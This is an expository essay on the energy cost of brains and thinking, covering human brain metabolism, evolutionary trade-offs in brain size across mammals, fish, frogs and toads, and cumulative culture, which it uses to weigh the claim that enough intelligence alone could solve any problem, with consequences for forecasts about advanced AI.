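# The energy cost of cognition and how far intelligence improves problem-solving

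## The argument and its terms

An animal needs a lot of food to grow a brain and keep it running. For more than a century, biologists have compared species to learn how brain size relates to mental ability. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied how people came to solve hard practical problems, often through trial and error and copying rather than through one person's brilliance. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use these findings to question how much a machine could achieve by being far more intelligent than any human.

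*Myotragus balearicus*, the extinct mouse goat of the Balearic Islands, had a very small brain for its size. Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei*, give it an encephalization quotient of 0.44. The quotient is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass predicted for its body size from the trend among its relatives, here the even-toed hoofed mammals, so the mouse goat's brain had less than half the predicted mass. How much of the shrinking happened on the islands is far less certain. Vincent and Bertrand (2025) cite Köhler and Moyà-Solà (2004) and Palombo and colleagues (2008) for a reduction of 45 to 50 percent, and Liakopoulou and colleagues (2024) for a reduction of perhaps only 17 percent, compared with relatives from the Late Miocene. Orgebin and colleagues point out that the mouse goat may even have inherited much of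 that smaller difference from its mainland ancestor.

The usual explanation is that a large brain stopped being worth the energy it used. With few predators around, a goat lost little by seeing and reacting less well. Researchers disagree about the food supply: *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* mentions increased competition for limited food, whereas Orgebin and colleagues describe a release from resource limitation. Islands do not always shrink brains. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports that the dwarf fox of California's Channel Islands has a larger brain than expected for its body size.

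Still, if intelligence is so useful, why is there not more of it? Brains can evolve quickly. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* estimates that relative brain mass changed at 23 times the mammalian background rate on the branch leading to humans. Most lineages showed no such change. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask a version of this question of anyone who proposes to enhance the human body or mind: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

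### The argument in five steps

One answer to the question leads, by stages, to a conclusion about machines.

1. Brains are costly to build and to run.
2. So natural selection favours more intelligence only where it pays, in survival and offspring, for what it costs.
3. People solved many of their hard problems through cumulative culture (techniques that improve over generations of copying and modification) and not through individual insight.
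4. So the sufficiency claim, that enough intelligence by itself solves any problem that can be solved, is false or at least unsupported.
5. So forecasts about advanced AI that rest on the sufficiency claim are weaker than they look.

Writers seldom need all five steps. *Limits to Learning*, an essay about AI, starts from the third, using Joseph Henrich's 2015 book on cultural learning, *The Secret of Our Success*, to argue that data place a fundamental limit on what people call intelligence.

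### Costs, selection and culture

*Cognition* means taking in, storing and using information to guide behaviour, deliberately or not, so a honeybee finding its way through a maze is using cognition. *Intelligence* is the narrower ability of a single person, animal or machine to find good solutions across many kinds of problem. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* suggests that people, like bees in a hive, can become smarter together without further biological evolution. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the definition here covers only individuals because counting a whole society's know-how as intelligence would make culture a form of intelligence, and the third step, which treats culture as an alternative to intelligence, would be false by definition.

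"The energy cost of thinking" can refer to two quantities. The *upkeep cost* is the energy needed to build a brain and keep it running, whatever it is doing. According to Scientific American, an adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight and burns about 20 percent of the calories a person uses at rest. The *task cost* is the energy a mental task uses above rest, such as the extra energy a student burns doing long division instead of staring out of the window. The argument's first step concerns upkeep. It would stand even if long division took almost no extra energy, because the student's brain needs energy all day either way.

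*Fitness* is an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring. A mouse that raises six young to adulthood is fitter than a cleverer mouse that raises four.

Selection on a trait is *direct* when the trait itself changes fitness, as when birds that remember where they hid their seeds starve less often in winter. Selection is *indirect* when a trait changes because it is genetically correlated with another trait under selection. For example, a farmer who breeds only from the largest sheep may also end up with larger brains in the flock. This makes it harder to explain why a brain grew or shrank, since the reason may have little to do with thinking.

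*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and techniques that people improve over generations by copying and modifying them, like a bread recipe that each baker in a family changes a little before passing it on. The recipe improves through *selective retention*, in which the family keeps the changes that make a better loaf and drops the rest. This can work even if no one in the family knows what yeast is.

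### Brain size, energy, performance and success

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating brain size, brain energy use, performance on measured cognitive tasks, and success in the world. These are only loosely connected, so evidence about one can lead to wrong conclusions about another.

A cow's brain is well over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American. A bigger body has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, and much of the extra brain tissue is used for that. Biologists therefore prefer *relative brain size*, which compares an animal's brain size with what they would expect for its body size. Even within one species, the link between brain size and cognitive capacity is modest. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 in humans, which means that brain size accounts for roughly a ninth (0.33 squared)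 of the variation in cognitive capacity between people.

Performance also doesn't rise in proportion to energy use. According to Scientific American, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre along which a nerve cell sends its signals, doubles the energy it uses but speeds up the signal by only about 40 percent. A brain that uses more energy may be faster, but it isn't necessarily.

The gap between cognitive performance and worldly success is even wider. *Against Intelligence*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical king who leaves the throne to the bravest and smartest of his ten sons. More than a million of the king's hundred million subjects are braver and smarter than that son, but this doesn't help them because only the king's sons are candidates.

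These distinctions are hard to apply to the mouse goat. A skull gives the volume of the brain and a rough idea of its parts, from which one can guess how much energy the brain used. The animal's intelligence can't be tested, so it has to be inferred from anatomy. The genus left bones in Majorca's deposits from both the Pliocene and the Pleistocene, so a small brain seems to have been adequate by the standard of fitness.

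### What bears on each step

Measurements of energy use in whole bodies and brain tissue, along with comparisons between species, bear on the first step. They can establish how much energy a brain uses, but not how valuable it is. The same distinction applies to other systems that use a lot of energy. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a finding that activating the immune system raised the resting metabolic rate of birds by 29 percent, which does not show that people overrate immunity.

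The second step, that selection favours intelligence only where its benefits exceed its costs, is nearly a truism, since the same holds for any trait. The more interesting question is how often the benefits fall short, which is an empirical matter. Comparisons between species provide some evidence. Among passerines, or perching birds, migratory species tend to have substantially smaller brains for their body size than resident species, and *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds* concludes that "larger is not always better". But species differ in many ways at once. Breeding experiments get closer to cause and effect, because researchers choose which animals reproduce and then see what else changes. Field studies can show whether cleverer wild animals leave more young. Mathematical models show which combinations of costs and benefits could produce a brain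 of a given size, though not which combination did.

The claim about cumulative culture is a separate premise that does not follow from anything about energy. It needs its own evidence, chiefly case histories of traditional technologies and laboratory experiments in which people copy or invent. Data on test scores and research output also help, by showing how much individual ability adds when people share the same culture. Case histories can show that a community arrived at a technique without understanding it, but this leaves open whether a cleverer person could have found it sooner. Copying well also takes cognition, so culture still depends partly on intelligence.

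In the fourth step, "false" and "unsupported" require very different evidence. Showing that the sufficiency claim is false requires a problem that has a solution but that intelligence alone, in any amount, would not solve. Formal results about search, prediction and bottlenecks might supply one, but evidence about goats and birds cannot. (A *bottleneck* is a step that better thinking does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole.) The usual reason for believing the claim is the success of our own species, so a different explanation of that success is enough to show that the claim is unsupported. The biological and cultural evidence can at most show this.

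A trait can also be useful even though evolution did not favour it. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three ways in which an enhancement could be a good idea even though evolution never produced it. First, the trade-offs may have changed. Calories were scarce for our ancestors but are plentiful for most people in rich countries, and caesarean sections loosen the old limit on the size of a newborn's head. Second, people may value things that evolution did not select for, such as proving a theorem. Third, evolution may have lacked a tool or material that engineers have. Bostrom and Sandberg are writing about enhancing humans, and they take seriously the worry that meddling with complex evolved systems often backfires, but their reasons apply to machines with little change. A computer does not have to forage for food or fit through a birth canal. The limits that evolution reached in humans are therefore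 weak evidence about what a more intelligent machine could do.

The evidence relevant to the last step is the record of what more capable AI systems have and have not solved, along with the forecasts themselves. The forecasts need a close reading to determine whether they rely on the sufficiency claim at all.

### The sufficiency claim and its weaker relative

The sufficiency claim already excludes the impossible, so a perpetual-motion machine is not a counterexample. The part open to challenge is "by itself". Taken literally, it rules out further experiments, materials that someone has to dig up and ship, and waiting for a cell culture to grow.

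Few people explicitly defend the sufficiency claim. *Against Intelligence*, which attacks something like it, calls its target a "partially unspoken view" and states it as the milder belief that intelligence is the key to *most* problems. One critic in the comments under the essay agrees that superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) would not be omnipotent. To that extent the claim is a straw man, but an argument can still depend on it as an unstated premise. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence would cure a slow disease within a year, purely because of how intelligent it would be, has assumed that nothing but thinking stands in the way, not even the time it takes to see whether patients get better.

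The weaker claim is that more intelligence usually helps, at a rate that varies by problem. This rate, called the *returns to intelligence*, is how much better the solution becomes for a given increase in intelligence, other things equal. In chess the returns can stay high through large increases in intelligence, because the board shows a player everything about the position. They are lower for the physicists in *Against Intelligence* who must wait four days for a shipment of niobium before they can run the next experiment. If such waiting takes up a quarter of a project's time, even instantaneous thought makes the project at most four times faster. The standard reply is that people overestimate the share of waiting because they underestimate how much a very effective thinker could work out from existing data. Another commenter reports this reply but is not much persuaded by it.

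Critics of the strong claim can end up denying the weak one. *Against Intelligence* starts from the modest point that perfect thinking does not solve all problems, but by the end its author doubts that intelligence is "incredibly useful for, well, anything", apart from exceptions such as chess. A commenter objects that this position is much more extreme and requires another explanation for the success of *Homo sapiens*. Cumulative culture is the obvious candidate, which is why the third step matters so much.

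Many forecasts about AI depend only on the weaker claim. One commenter on the essay suggests that machines with general intelligence, using only today's science and technology, could raise the whole world to first-world living standards and end the need for human work. That may be wrong, but it does not assume that intelligence solves everything, so refuting the sufficiency claim would not refute it. An objector would have to show that the returns to intelligence are low in farming, building, nursing and the other work people now do.

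## What thinking costs the body

Measurements of human energy use support the first step of the argument, that brains take a lot of energy to build and run. They also show that nearly all of the energy a brain uses goes to upkeep, and that hard thought raises its use only a few percent above the resting level. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains are expensive, but cognition is often cheap*, argue that many researchers have wrongly inferred from the brain's high energy use that thinking itself always takes a lot of energy.

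### How researchers measure it

Cells run on adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which they make mostly by burning glucose with oxygen. Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain is highly invasive, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), so researchers usually measure the fuel instead.

FDG-PET is the standard method for measuring the brain's glucose use. A volunteer receives an injection of fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG), a radioactive compound similar to glucose. Brain cells take it up as they would glucose but cannot break it down past an early stage, so it collects wherever glucose use is high, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects the radiation. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scan measures how fast each region takes in glucose but not what happens to the glucose afterwards.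 Traditional FDG-PET also produces a single image, which combines the glucose uptake from everything the person did between injection and scan. A newer version tracks uptake at intervals of less than a minute.

A cell gets 30 to 32 molecules of ATP from burning a molecule of glucose completely with oxygen, but only 2 from the first stage, which needs no oxygen. *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* (1988) reports that neural activity raised glucose uptake by 51 percent but oxygen use by only 5 percent. If each molecule of unburned glucose yielded 2 molecules of ATP, the local energy supply rose by only about 9 percent. The gap between glucose uptake and oxygen use is itself disputed. *Where Is the Oxygen?* (2025), a review, dismisses the non-oxidative use of glucose during brain activity as a mirage.

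Oxygen use is easier to measure for the brain as a whole. Researchers measure the difference in oxygen content between the blood entering and leaving the brain, then multiply it by the rate of blood flow. *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes the classic result of about 50 millilitres a minute, or 20 percent of what the body needs at rest. The body releases about 20 kilojoules for each litre of oxygen it uses to burn food, so 50 millilitres a minute comes to about 17 watts. Any error in the blood flow measurement makes the result wrong by the same proportion, and the method doesn't show which regions used the oxygen.

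Magnetic resonance spectroscopy measures the concentrations of chemicals in a patch of brain. With labelled carbon, it can also follow the later stages of glucose metabolism, which FDG-PET misses. But a concentration doesn't show how fast cells make or use a chemical. Lactate, for example, can hold steady while cells both make it and use it up faster. Perhaps partly for this reason, results vary widely. In some of the studies that Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka reviewed, lactate more than doubled during a task, and in others it didn't change. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures energy use even less directly. It follows the oxygen level of the blood, and researchers still don't fully understand how that relates to the energy neurons use.

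Whole-body calorimetry calculates energy use from the oxygen a person consumes and the carbon dioxide they produce. It measures the whole body's energy use, so it accounts for any savings outside the brain, but it can't separate the brain's use from the effects of posture, fidgeting and stress.

### The upkeep cost

The brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's resting energy, or about 17 watts. Jamadar and colleagues call this remarkably efficient for what the brain does, and compare it with the roughly 2 megawatts a large computing cluster draws.

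The brain takes a much larger share of the body's energy in young children than in adults. At the peak of early development it uses up to half of the energy the body needs at rest, according to Jamadar and colleagues. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka put the peak at around age five and at almost 45 percent of total energy expenditure, which includes physical activity. Much of this energy probably goes into making new connections between nerve cells and then pruning them.

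The brain's grey matter contains the cell bodies of its neurons and most of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Grey matter uses about 70 percent of its energy for signalling. According to Jamadar and colleagues, transmission across synapses takes 49 percent of the grey-matter total, action potentials (the electrical pulses that neurons send along their fibres) take 9 percent, calcium activity at the synapse takes 8 percent, and recycling the chemicals that carry the signal takes 4 percent. About 20 percent maintains resting potentials, the voltages across cell membranes that keep neurons ready to fire, and 11 percent goes to housekeeping. These figures add to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. White matter, the long-distance wiring, uses 18 percent of its energy for signalling and 58 percent for resting potentials.

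These shares are much less certain than the total because they come from combining physiological recordings with models. Jamadar and colleagues also cite an estimate for rodents in which action potentials use 47 percent of the energy in grey matter, about five times their share in the other breakdown.

The 70 percent spent on signalling includes signalling that continues when a person has no task to do. A resting muscle can cut its oxygen consumption to a seventieth of what it uses in intense exercise, but the brain's consumption varies far less. A person lying in a scanner with closed eyes still hears the machine and feels the table, and their mind wanders. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite evidence that neurons may even need some spontaneous firing to avoid a build-up of toxic oxygen compounds. When researchers kept mice short of food, neurons in the visual cortex fired as often as before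 and saved energy through looser control of their resting potentials. A much quieter brain would use less energy but, according to theoretical work that Jamadar and colleagues describe, would be slow to start on a task.

### The task cost

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking raises glucose consumption by about 5 percent above rest. Individual brain regions can show much larger increases. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that regional glucose and oxygen use rarely changes by more than 25 percent, and that any reading of the data supports a change of at most about 50 percent.

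Rises in regional energy use are a poor guide to the change across the whole brain, because use in other regions often falls at the same time. The default mode network, a set of regions active during daydreaming and rest, typically becomes less active when a person turns to an outside task. Few studies have measured the whole brain, and their results range from no significant effect to an increase of about 10 percent. *Does mental activity change the oxidative metabolism of the brain?* (Roland, Eriksson and colleagues, 1987) reported the high figure, for oxygen use during purely mental activity. Five percent is best read as a typical value within that range.

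Harder problems take more energy than easy ones, but the difference seems to be small compared with the increase from rest to doing any task. Jamadar and colleagues describe a study combining PET with fMRI in which brain activity and glucose use reorganised most when people went from rest to an easy version of a task, and changed little more when they did the difficult version.

A worked example gives a sense of scale. Assume that a person's resting metabolism is 80 watts. (This is a round number chosen for the example, and the true figure varies with size, age and sex.) The brain's 20 percent share is 16 watts, close to the measured 17. Five percent of that is the task cost:

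80 W × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.8 W

Over eight hours, the extra 0.8 watts a task uses adds up to about 23,000 joules, or 5.5 kilocalories (kcal), roughly the energy in a third of a teaspoon of sugar. The brain's upkeep uses about 110 kcal in the same period. If the task used an extra 10 percent of that, the top of the measured range, it would use 11 kcal.

Slow walking uses about twice as much energy as lying still, so it adds 80 watts for this person. Five minutes of it uses as much extra energy as the whole working day of hard thought.

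### The chess claim

A popular claim is that chess players burn 6,000 kcal a day during tournaments. This is at least twice what an average person uses, so the game would have to account for at least 3,000 kcal. Spread over 24 hours, 3,000 kcal is 145 watts, about nine times the power the entire brain uses.

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka could not trace the source of the calorie figure for chess players. They suspect that someone converted players' high heart rates at tense moments into calories. Heart rate is a fair guide to energy use during exercise, when working muscles need more oxygen, but fear also raises it in people who are sitting still. *The tell-tale heart* (Leone, Petroni and colleagues, 2012) reports that players' heart rates changed before they conceived a plan or blundered, and after their opponent blundered. None of those events requires much energy. In the laboratory, professional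 players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest. Some players reportedly lose weight at tournaments, even though they eat more. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka don't rule out that these players burn many calories, but think stress is a better explanation than thought.

The wider data on sedentary work are confused in similar ways. In surveys, energy use during reading, writing and studying ranges from the basal metabolic rate to 50 percent above it. But basal rate is what a person uses lying down, and people mostly read sitting up, so these figures include the energy used to sit. When researchers compare reading in a chair with just sitting in it, they find a tiny difference or none.

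Studies of competitive video gaming have had mixed results. *Acute Effects of Esports on the Cardiovascular System and Energy Expenditure* (2022) found no change in amateurs' energy expenditure over 30 minutes of play. *Characteristics of energy metabolism and stress load in elite MOBA E-sports athletes* (2026) found that elite players used more oxygen and energy than at rest, with the largest increase early in the game. Elite players may well think harder than amateurs, but they may also tense their muscles more, move their hands faster and care more about winning. Breath measurements can't separate the effects of these differences, so the increase isn't good evidence that the mental task itself uses much energy.

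### Why hard thinking feels costly

People do avoid mental effort, as if it used up a limited resource. Experimenters often study this with the *N*-back task, in which a participant watches a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. The task feels much more effortful when *N* is three than when it is one. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) report in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that participants will give up money, and even choose physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels.

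The simplest explanation is that thinking uses up the brain's sugar. In 2007, Matthew Gailliot and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on blood glucose. In their typical experiment, people who had just done a task that took a lot of self-control did worse on a second demanding task, unless they had a glucose drink in between.

This account has not held up well. A later study failed to replicate the benefit of the drink, and other researchers have questioned whether the first task impairs the second at all. The amounts of energy involved don't fit the account either. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, point out that blood sugar drops much less during demanding tasks than it must to impair performance. Inzlicht and Marcora (2016), in *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little*, cite an estimate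 that an effortful task uses at most 0.2 extra calories, an amount already circulating in the brain. In the worked example, 0.2 kcal would fuel 17 minutes of hard thought. Inzlicht and Marcora add that a surprise gift, or a few moments thinking about one's core values, can restore self-control, which is hard to explain if the fuel has run out.

The main rival is the opportunity-cost account. Attention given to one problem can't be given to another, and the feeling of effort reflects the value of the best alternative being missed. On this view, tiredness is a prompt to do something else. The account explains why people work harder for more money, but Otto and colleagues see a weakness. If the best alternative to the *N*-back task is daydreaming, that is worth the same whether the letters are two places back or three, so the three-back task should feel no worse. A defender can reply that the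 harder task leaves less capacity free for daydreaming. That answers the objection, but Otto and colleagues worry that the theory may be too loose, because its predictions depend so heavily on how one defines the alternative.

One of three explanations for why thinking takes effort is based on opportunity costs. The brain uses overlapping patterns of activity for different tasks, which helps it apply what it learns in one task to another, but tasks that share a pattern interfere when run together. The brain therefore has to hold one task in place and shut the others out. On this account, effort reflects the value of the tasks it shuts out. Consistent with this, people find it more effortful to hold information in mind against distraction than to keep updating it.

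A second explanation measures effort by how far a person's beliefs have to move. If *p* is the probability someone gave each possible answer before thinking, and *q* the probability afterwards, the cost is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log₂[*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

Becoming certain of one answer out of two equally likely ones costs 1 bit, and one out of four costs 2 bits.

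The remaining explanation comes from network control theory, which calculates how much input it would take to move a network from one pattern of activity to another. The way the brain's regions connect makes some patterns hard to reach or hold, and concentrated thinking seems to depend on these patterns.

Otto and colleagues trained small artificial neural networks on the one-back and two-back tasks. The two-back task came out as more effortful under all three explanations, so the simulations don't show which one is right. The review also doesn't rule out energy as the source of effort, since the explanations based on belief change and on network control both assume that these processes use metabolic energy. But bits and the "energy" of a network model are not joules, and nobody has yet shown that they predict how much glucose a brain burns. People absorbed in a challenge that matches their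 skill often report little effort while concentrating hard, so the feeling of effort can't simply track the amount of controlled thinking.

Hard thinking may also affect the brain's chemistry in ways that have little to do with calories. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite a finding that long spells of demanding work led glutamate, a signalling chemical that is toxic in excess, to build up in the prefrontal cortex but not in the visual cortex. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* (2025) reports that people with more lactate and aspartate in part of the frontal cortex were more averse to mental effort. This is only a correlation across people, but it suggests that tiredness could have a physical basis even when the brain has plenty of fuel.

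### The case for a real energy limit

Some researchers think the energy demands of thinking are now played down too much. In *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, Halperin and Vigotsky (2024) define effort as the energy used to perform an action, and object to inferring from steady blood sugar that the brain's own consumption is constant. In animals, cognitive tasks have depleted glucose in particular brain regions even when blood glucose did not change. This is a good objection to the claim that thinking uses no extra energy, but a weaker one to the claim that it uses little, and Halperin and Vigotsky accept that the increase may be small compared with the baseline.

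Christie and Schrater propose a more specific mechanism, in which the brain paces itself like a marathon runner, limiting effort now to save some of a small energy reserve for later. The reserve is glycogen, a storage form of glucose held in astrocytes, the cells that support neurons. When experimenters cut off the glucose supply to a mouse's optic nerve, the nerve kept responding for up to 20 minutes while its glycogen ran down, and nerves with more glycogen lasted longer. The reserve also shrank, more slowly, when glucose was available. This mechanism would explain how fatigue could have an energetic cause while blood sugar barely changes. It also answers the objection about rewards, since a brain that has saved some of its reserve can still increase its effort when offered a reward.

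Very small rewards can restore mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effort draws on a protected reserve of glycogen. Inzlicht and Marcora, writing against a related theory, note that a polite exchange with another person can undo the after-effects of mental fatigue. Glycogen also supplies only an estimated 1 to 6 percent of the brain's energy under normal conditions. Christie and Schrater's proposal remains possible, but an experiment on an optic nerve is far from enough to explain why people put off mental work.

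Another argument is that small increases in energy use add up. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that fatigue evolved to save energy when food was scarce. According to the article, the extra 5 percent used during focused work adds up to a whole day's worth of the brain's energy after 20 days. That assumes working day and night; at eight hours a day, it would take 60 days. Padamsey may be right about the origin of fatigue, because natural selection can act on small differences, but our ancestors would have saved much more energy by walking less.

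Otto and colleagues say that about 80 percent of the brain's energy maintains its baseline state and the other 20 percent supports operations that vary with cognitive demand. That 20 percent is four times the usual figure, but the two numbers probably measure different things. Some of the 20 percent goes to daydreaming when a person is at rest, and starting a task redirects that energy instead of adding to it. Even if the whole 20 percent were extra, it would come to 3.2 watts in the worked example, or 22 kcal over eight hours.

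The better evidence for higher energy use comes from tasks that are new or unpredictable. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that energy use tends to be highest when people are learning a completely new skill, and can fall back to baseline after training. Highly unpredictable images raised regional oxygen use by around 10 percent compared with predictable ones. Most laboratory tasks are short and soon become familiar, so the average of 5 percent may understate the energy needed to work out something new, which is what intelligence is mainly for. Nobody has established an upper limit. The low figures also come almost entirely from mammals. In insects, forming a long-term memory can reduce survival when food is short.

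### Does a cleverer brain use more energy?

The best-known evidence suggests that a more intelligent brain, if anything, uses less energy. In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues scanned people with PET during a test of abstract reasoning and found that the brains of those who scored higher used less glucose. The task had no significant effect on the whole brain's average consumption. *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System* (2011) quotes Haier and colleagues' suggestion that poor performers engage extra circuits that are unnecessary or even get in the way. This idea became known as the *neural efficiency hypothesis*.

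According to *EEG theta and alpha oscillations during tactical decision-making* (2025), many later studies using other techniques agreed with Haier, but some conflicted. The supporting studies repeatedly found that people with higher IQs show weaker changes in one of the brain's electrical rhythms during a task. *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence* (2017) cites a review which concluded that Haier's pattern holds only for tasks of low to moderate difficulty. On very hard problems, able people may use more of their cortex than others, perhaps because they are still trying. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* (2021) found no relationship between changes in brain activation and intelligence, as measured by Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning. It used fMRI, whereas most of the support comes from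 PET and electrical recordings.

Part of the trouble is that the same problem is harder for some people than for others. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* (2012) warns that longer reaction times can produce a larger fMRI signal, so a slower person may seem to have a less efficient brain simply because they spent longer on the question. To address this, Dunst, Benedek and colleagues (2014), in *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands*, gave 28 people of lower intelligence easy and medium reasoning items and 30 people of higher intelligence medium and difficult ones, so that the items were about as hard for one group as for the other. Without such matching, apparent efficiency may reflect little more than finding the task easy.

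The debate also concerns only a small part of the brain's energy use. If a clever person does use a fifth less energy on a task, the saving in the worked example is 0.16 watts out of nearly 17, or about 1 percent of what the brain is using. Differences in baseline energy use between people of equal brain size could matter more, but brain scans taken during puzzles are not designed to find them.

Making a brain cleverer may still require more energy. Signalling in the regions that expanded most in human evolution uses up to 67 percent more energy than signalling in the older sensory and motor regions, according to Jamadar and colleagues. Otto and colleagues describe experiments in flies and mice in which releasing a natural brake on energy production in the neurons of memory circuits improved long-term memory. At least in those circuits, evolution had kept the brake in place even though more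 energy could improve performance.

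## Brain size and its costs across species

Whether a larger brain pays depends on what it adds to an animal's fitness as well as on its upkeep cost. Suppose a brain of size *x* brings a benefit of *b* ln(*x*) and costs *cx*, both in units of fitness, where *b* and *c* are positive numbers that depend on the species and where it lives. The net benefit is

F(*x*) = *b* ln(*x*) − *cx*

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Each doubling of the brain adds the same benefit, about 0.69*b*, but costs more than the last. Net benefit peaks where its slope, *b*/*x* − *c*, is zero, which is at *x* = *b*/*c*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, the best size is 5 and the net benefit is 6.1. A brain of size 8 would raise the benefit before costs from 16.1 to 20.8 but lower the net benefit to 4.8. Selection would then favour a smaller brain, even though it would be less capable.

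Halving *c*, the cost of each unit of brain tissue, doubles a species' best brain size and leaves the total cost at that size unchanged at *b*. These exact results depend on the benefit being logarithmic. If the benefit were *b*√*x*, halving *c* would quadruple the best size.

The model is most useful for distinguishing whether a species might have a small brain because a larger one would bring few benefits or because it would have serious drawbacks. Isler and van Schaik suggest in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if the benefits of a large brain are similar across species, most of the variation in brain size among living primates could come from how well each species avoids the drawbacks.

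### Three hypotheses

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive tissue hypothesis* in 1995. According to *Brains and guts in human evolution*, brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, yet mammals with relatively large brains don't have relatively high basal metabolic rates. Some other organ must therefore use less. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and humans have a small one for a primate of our size. The hypothesis predicts that larger brains go with smaller guts.

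Under the broader *expensive brain hypothesis*, an animal can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less on anything else, including movement, growth and reproduction. The hypothesis also predicts smaller brains where food regularly runs short, because an animal can't reduce its brain's energy use during a famine. This breadth makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, since an animal that hasn't saved energy on its gut may have saved it elsewhere.

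According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, larger brains help animals change their behaviour when conditions change, for instance by finding new food when the usual kind disappears, so brains should be larger in variable environments. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) treats this hypothesis and the expensive brain hypothesis as complementary, and they can both be true. But they predict opposite effects of hard winters, which make flexible behaviour more valuable and a large brain harder to supply with energy. In the model, *b* and *c* both rise, and the best brain size depends on which rises by the larger proportion.

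### Guts, fat and seasons

The trade-off between brain size and gut size still appeared when Aiello and Wheeler's primate data were reanalysed to account for shared ancestry. But Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, then tested it in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and did not find it. They did find that mammals with larger brains tend to carry less fat. They interpret fat and brains as alternative ways of surviving famine, since fat stores energy and a larger brain helps an animal find more.

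The prediction found more support in fish. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, measured 490 cichlids of 54 species from Lake Tanganyika and found that larger brains went with shorter guts, after allowing for body mass, diet and ancestry. But the effect looks tiny. Taken at face value, their regression coefficient means a fish with twice the gut length has a brain about 1 percent smaller. They also used how deep each species lives as a stand-in for its metabolic rate, which falls in deeper water, and found no link between depth and brain size.

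Energy use may limit brain size more tightly in cold-blooded animals. A gram of fish or frog brain uses about as much energy as a gram of mammal brain, but the rest of the body uses less than a tenth as much, so the brain takes a larger share of the total. Birds in more variable climates tend to have larger brains, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. But in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017) found that among 30 species of Chinese frogs, relative brain size was smaller where temperature varied more. They suggest that the larger share of energy used by frogs' brains could explain this apparent difference.

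The frog result is fragile. Luo and colleagues found no significant link with variation in rainfall or the length of the dry season. They report a *P*-value of 0.048 for temperature, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but that figure looks wrong. The *t*-statistic, which compares the size of an effect with its uncertainty, was slightly smaller for temperature (1.907, ignoring its sign) than for the dry season (1.919), so temperature's *P*-value should be higher than the dry season's, which was 0.066. An analysis that included all the climate measures together gave a *P*-value of 0.022 for temperature.

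If energy is the main constraint on brain size, toads that live high in the mountains should have smaller brains, because the cold shortens the time they have to feed. *Brain size variation along altitudinal gradients in the Asiatic Toad* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) covers 325 toads collected at 11 sites between 785 and 3,239 metres. Relative brain size fell with altitude in the pooled data, but separate analyses of the two mountain ranges found a significant decline in only one.

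In *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected the same decline in Minshan toads, along with trade-offs between the brain and other organs. They dissected 107 males and 60 females from three sites between 2,594 and 3,441 metres. Relative brain mass did not change significantly with altitude, and toads with heavier brains tended to have heavier guts, livers, kidneys, lungs and testes. The only trade-off appeared in the 24 females from the middle site, where those with larger brains tended to have smaller ovaries (*P* = 0.041). Chance alone would produce about one result that strong in 21 tests (seven organs at three sites).

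To explain the missing trade-offs, they suggest that beetles living around grazing yaks keep the highest toads well fed, but they did not measure the food supply. If a high mountain counts as harsh when a trade-off appears and as rich in food when it doesn't, no result from these toads could count as evidence against the expensive brain hypothesis. More generally, trade-offs can exist without showing up in a comparison of individuals, because a toad that catches more food has more energy for everything, just as richer households tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars.

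### How parents pay for brains

The most consistent evidence for an energy limit concerns young animals, which have to build and run their brains before they have learned enough to feed themselves well. Van Schaik and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem and argue that large brains could evolve only where parents supplied the energy, through eggs, pregnancy, milk or food.

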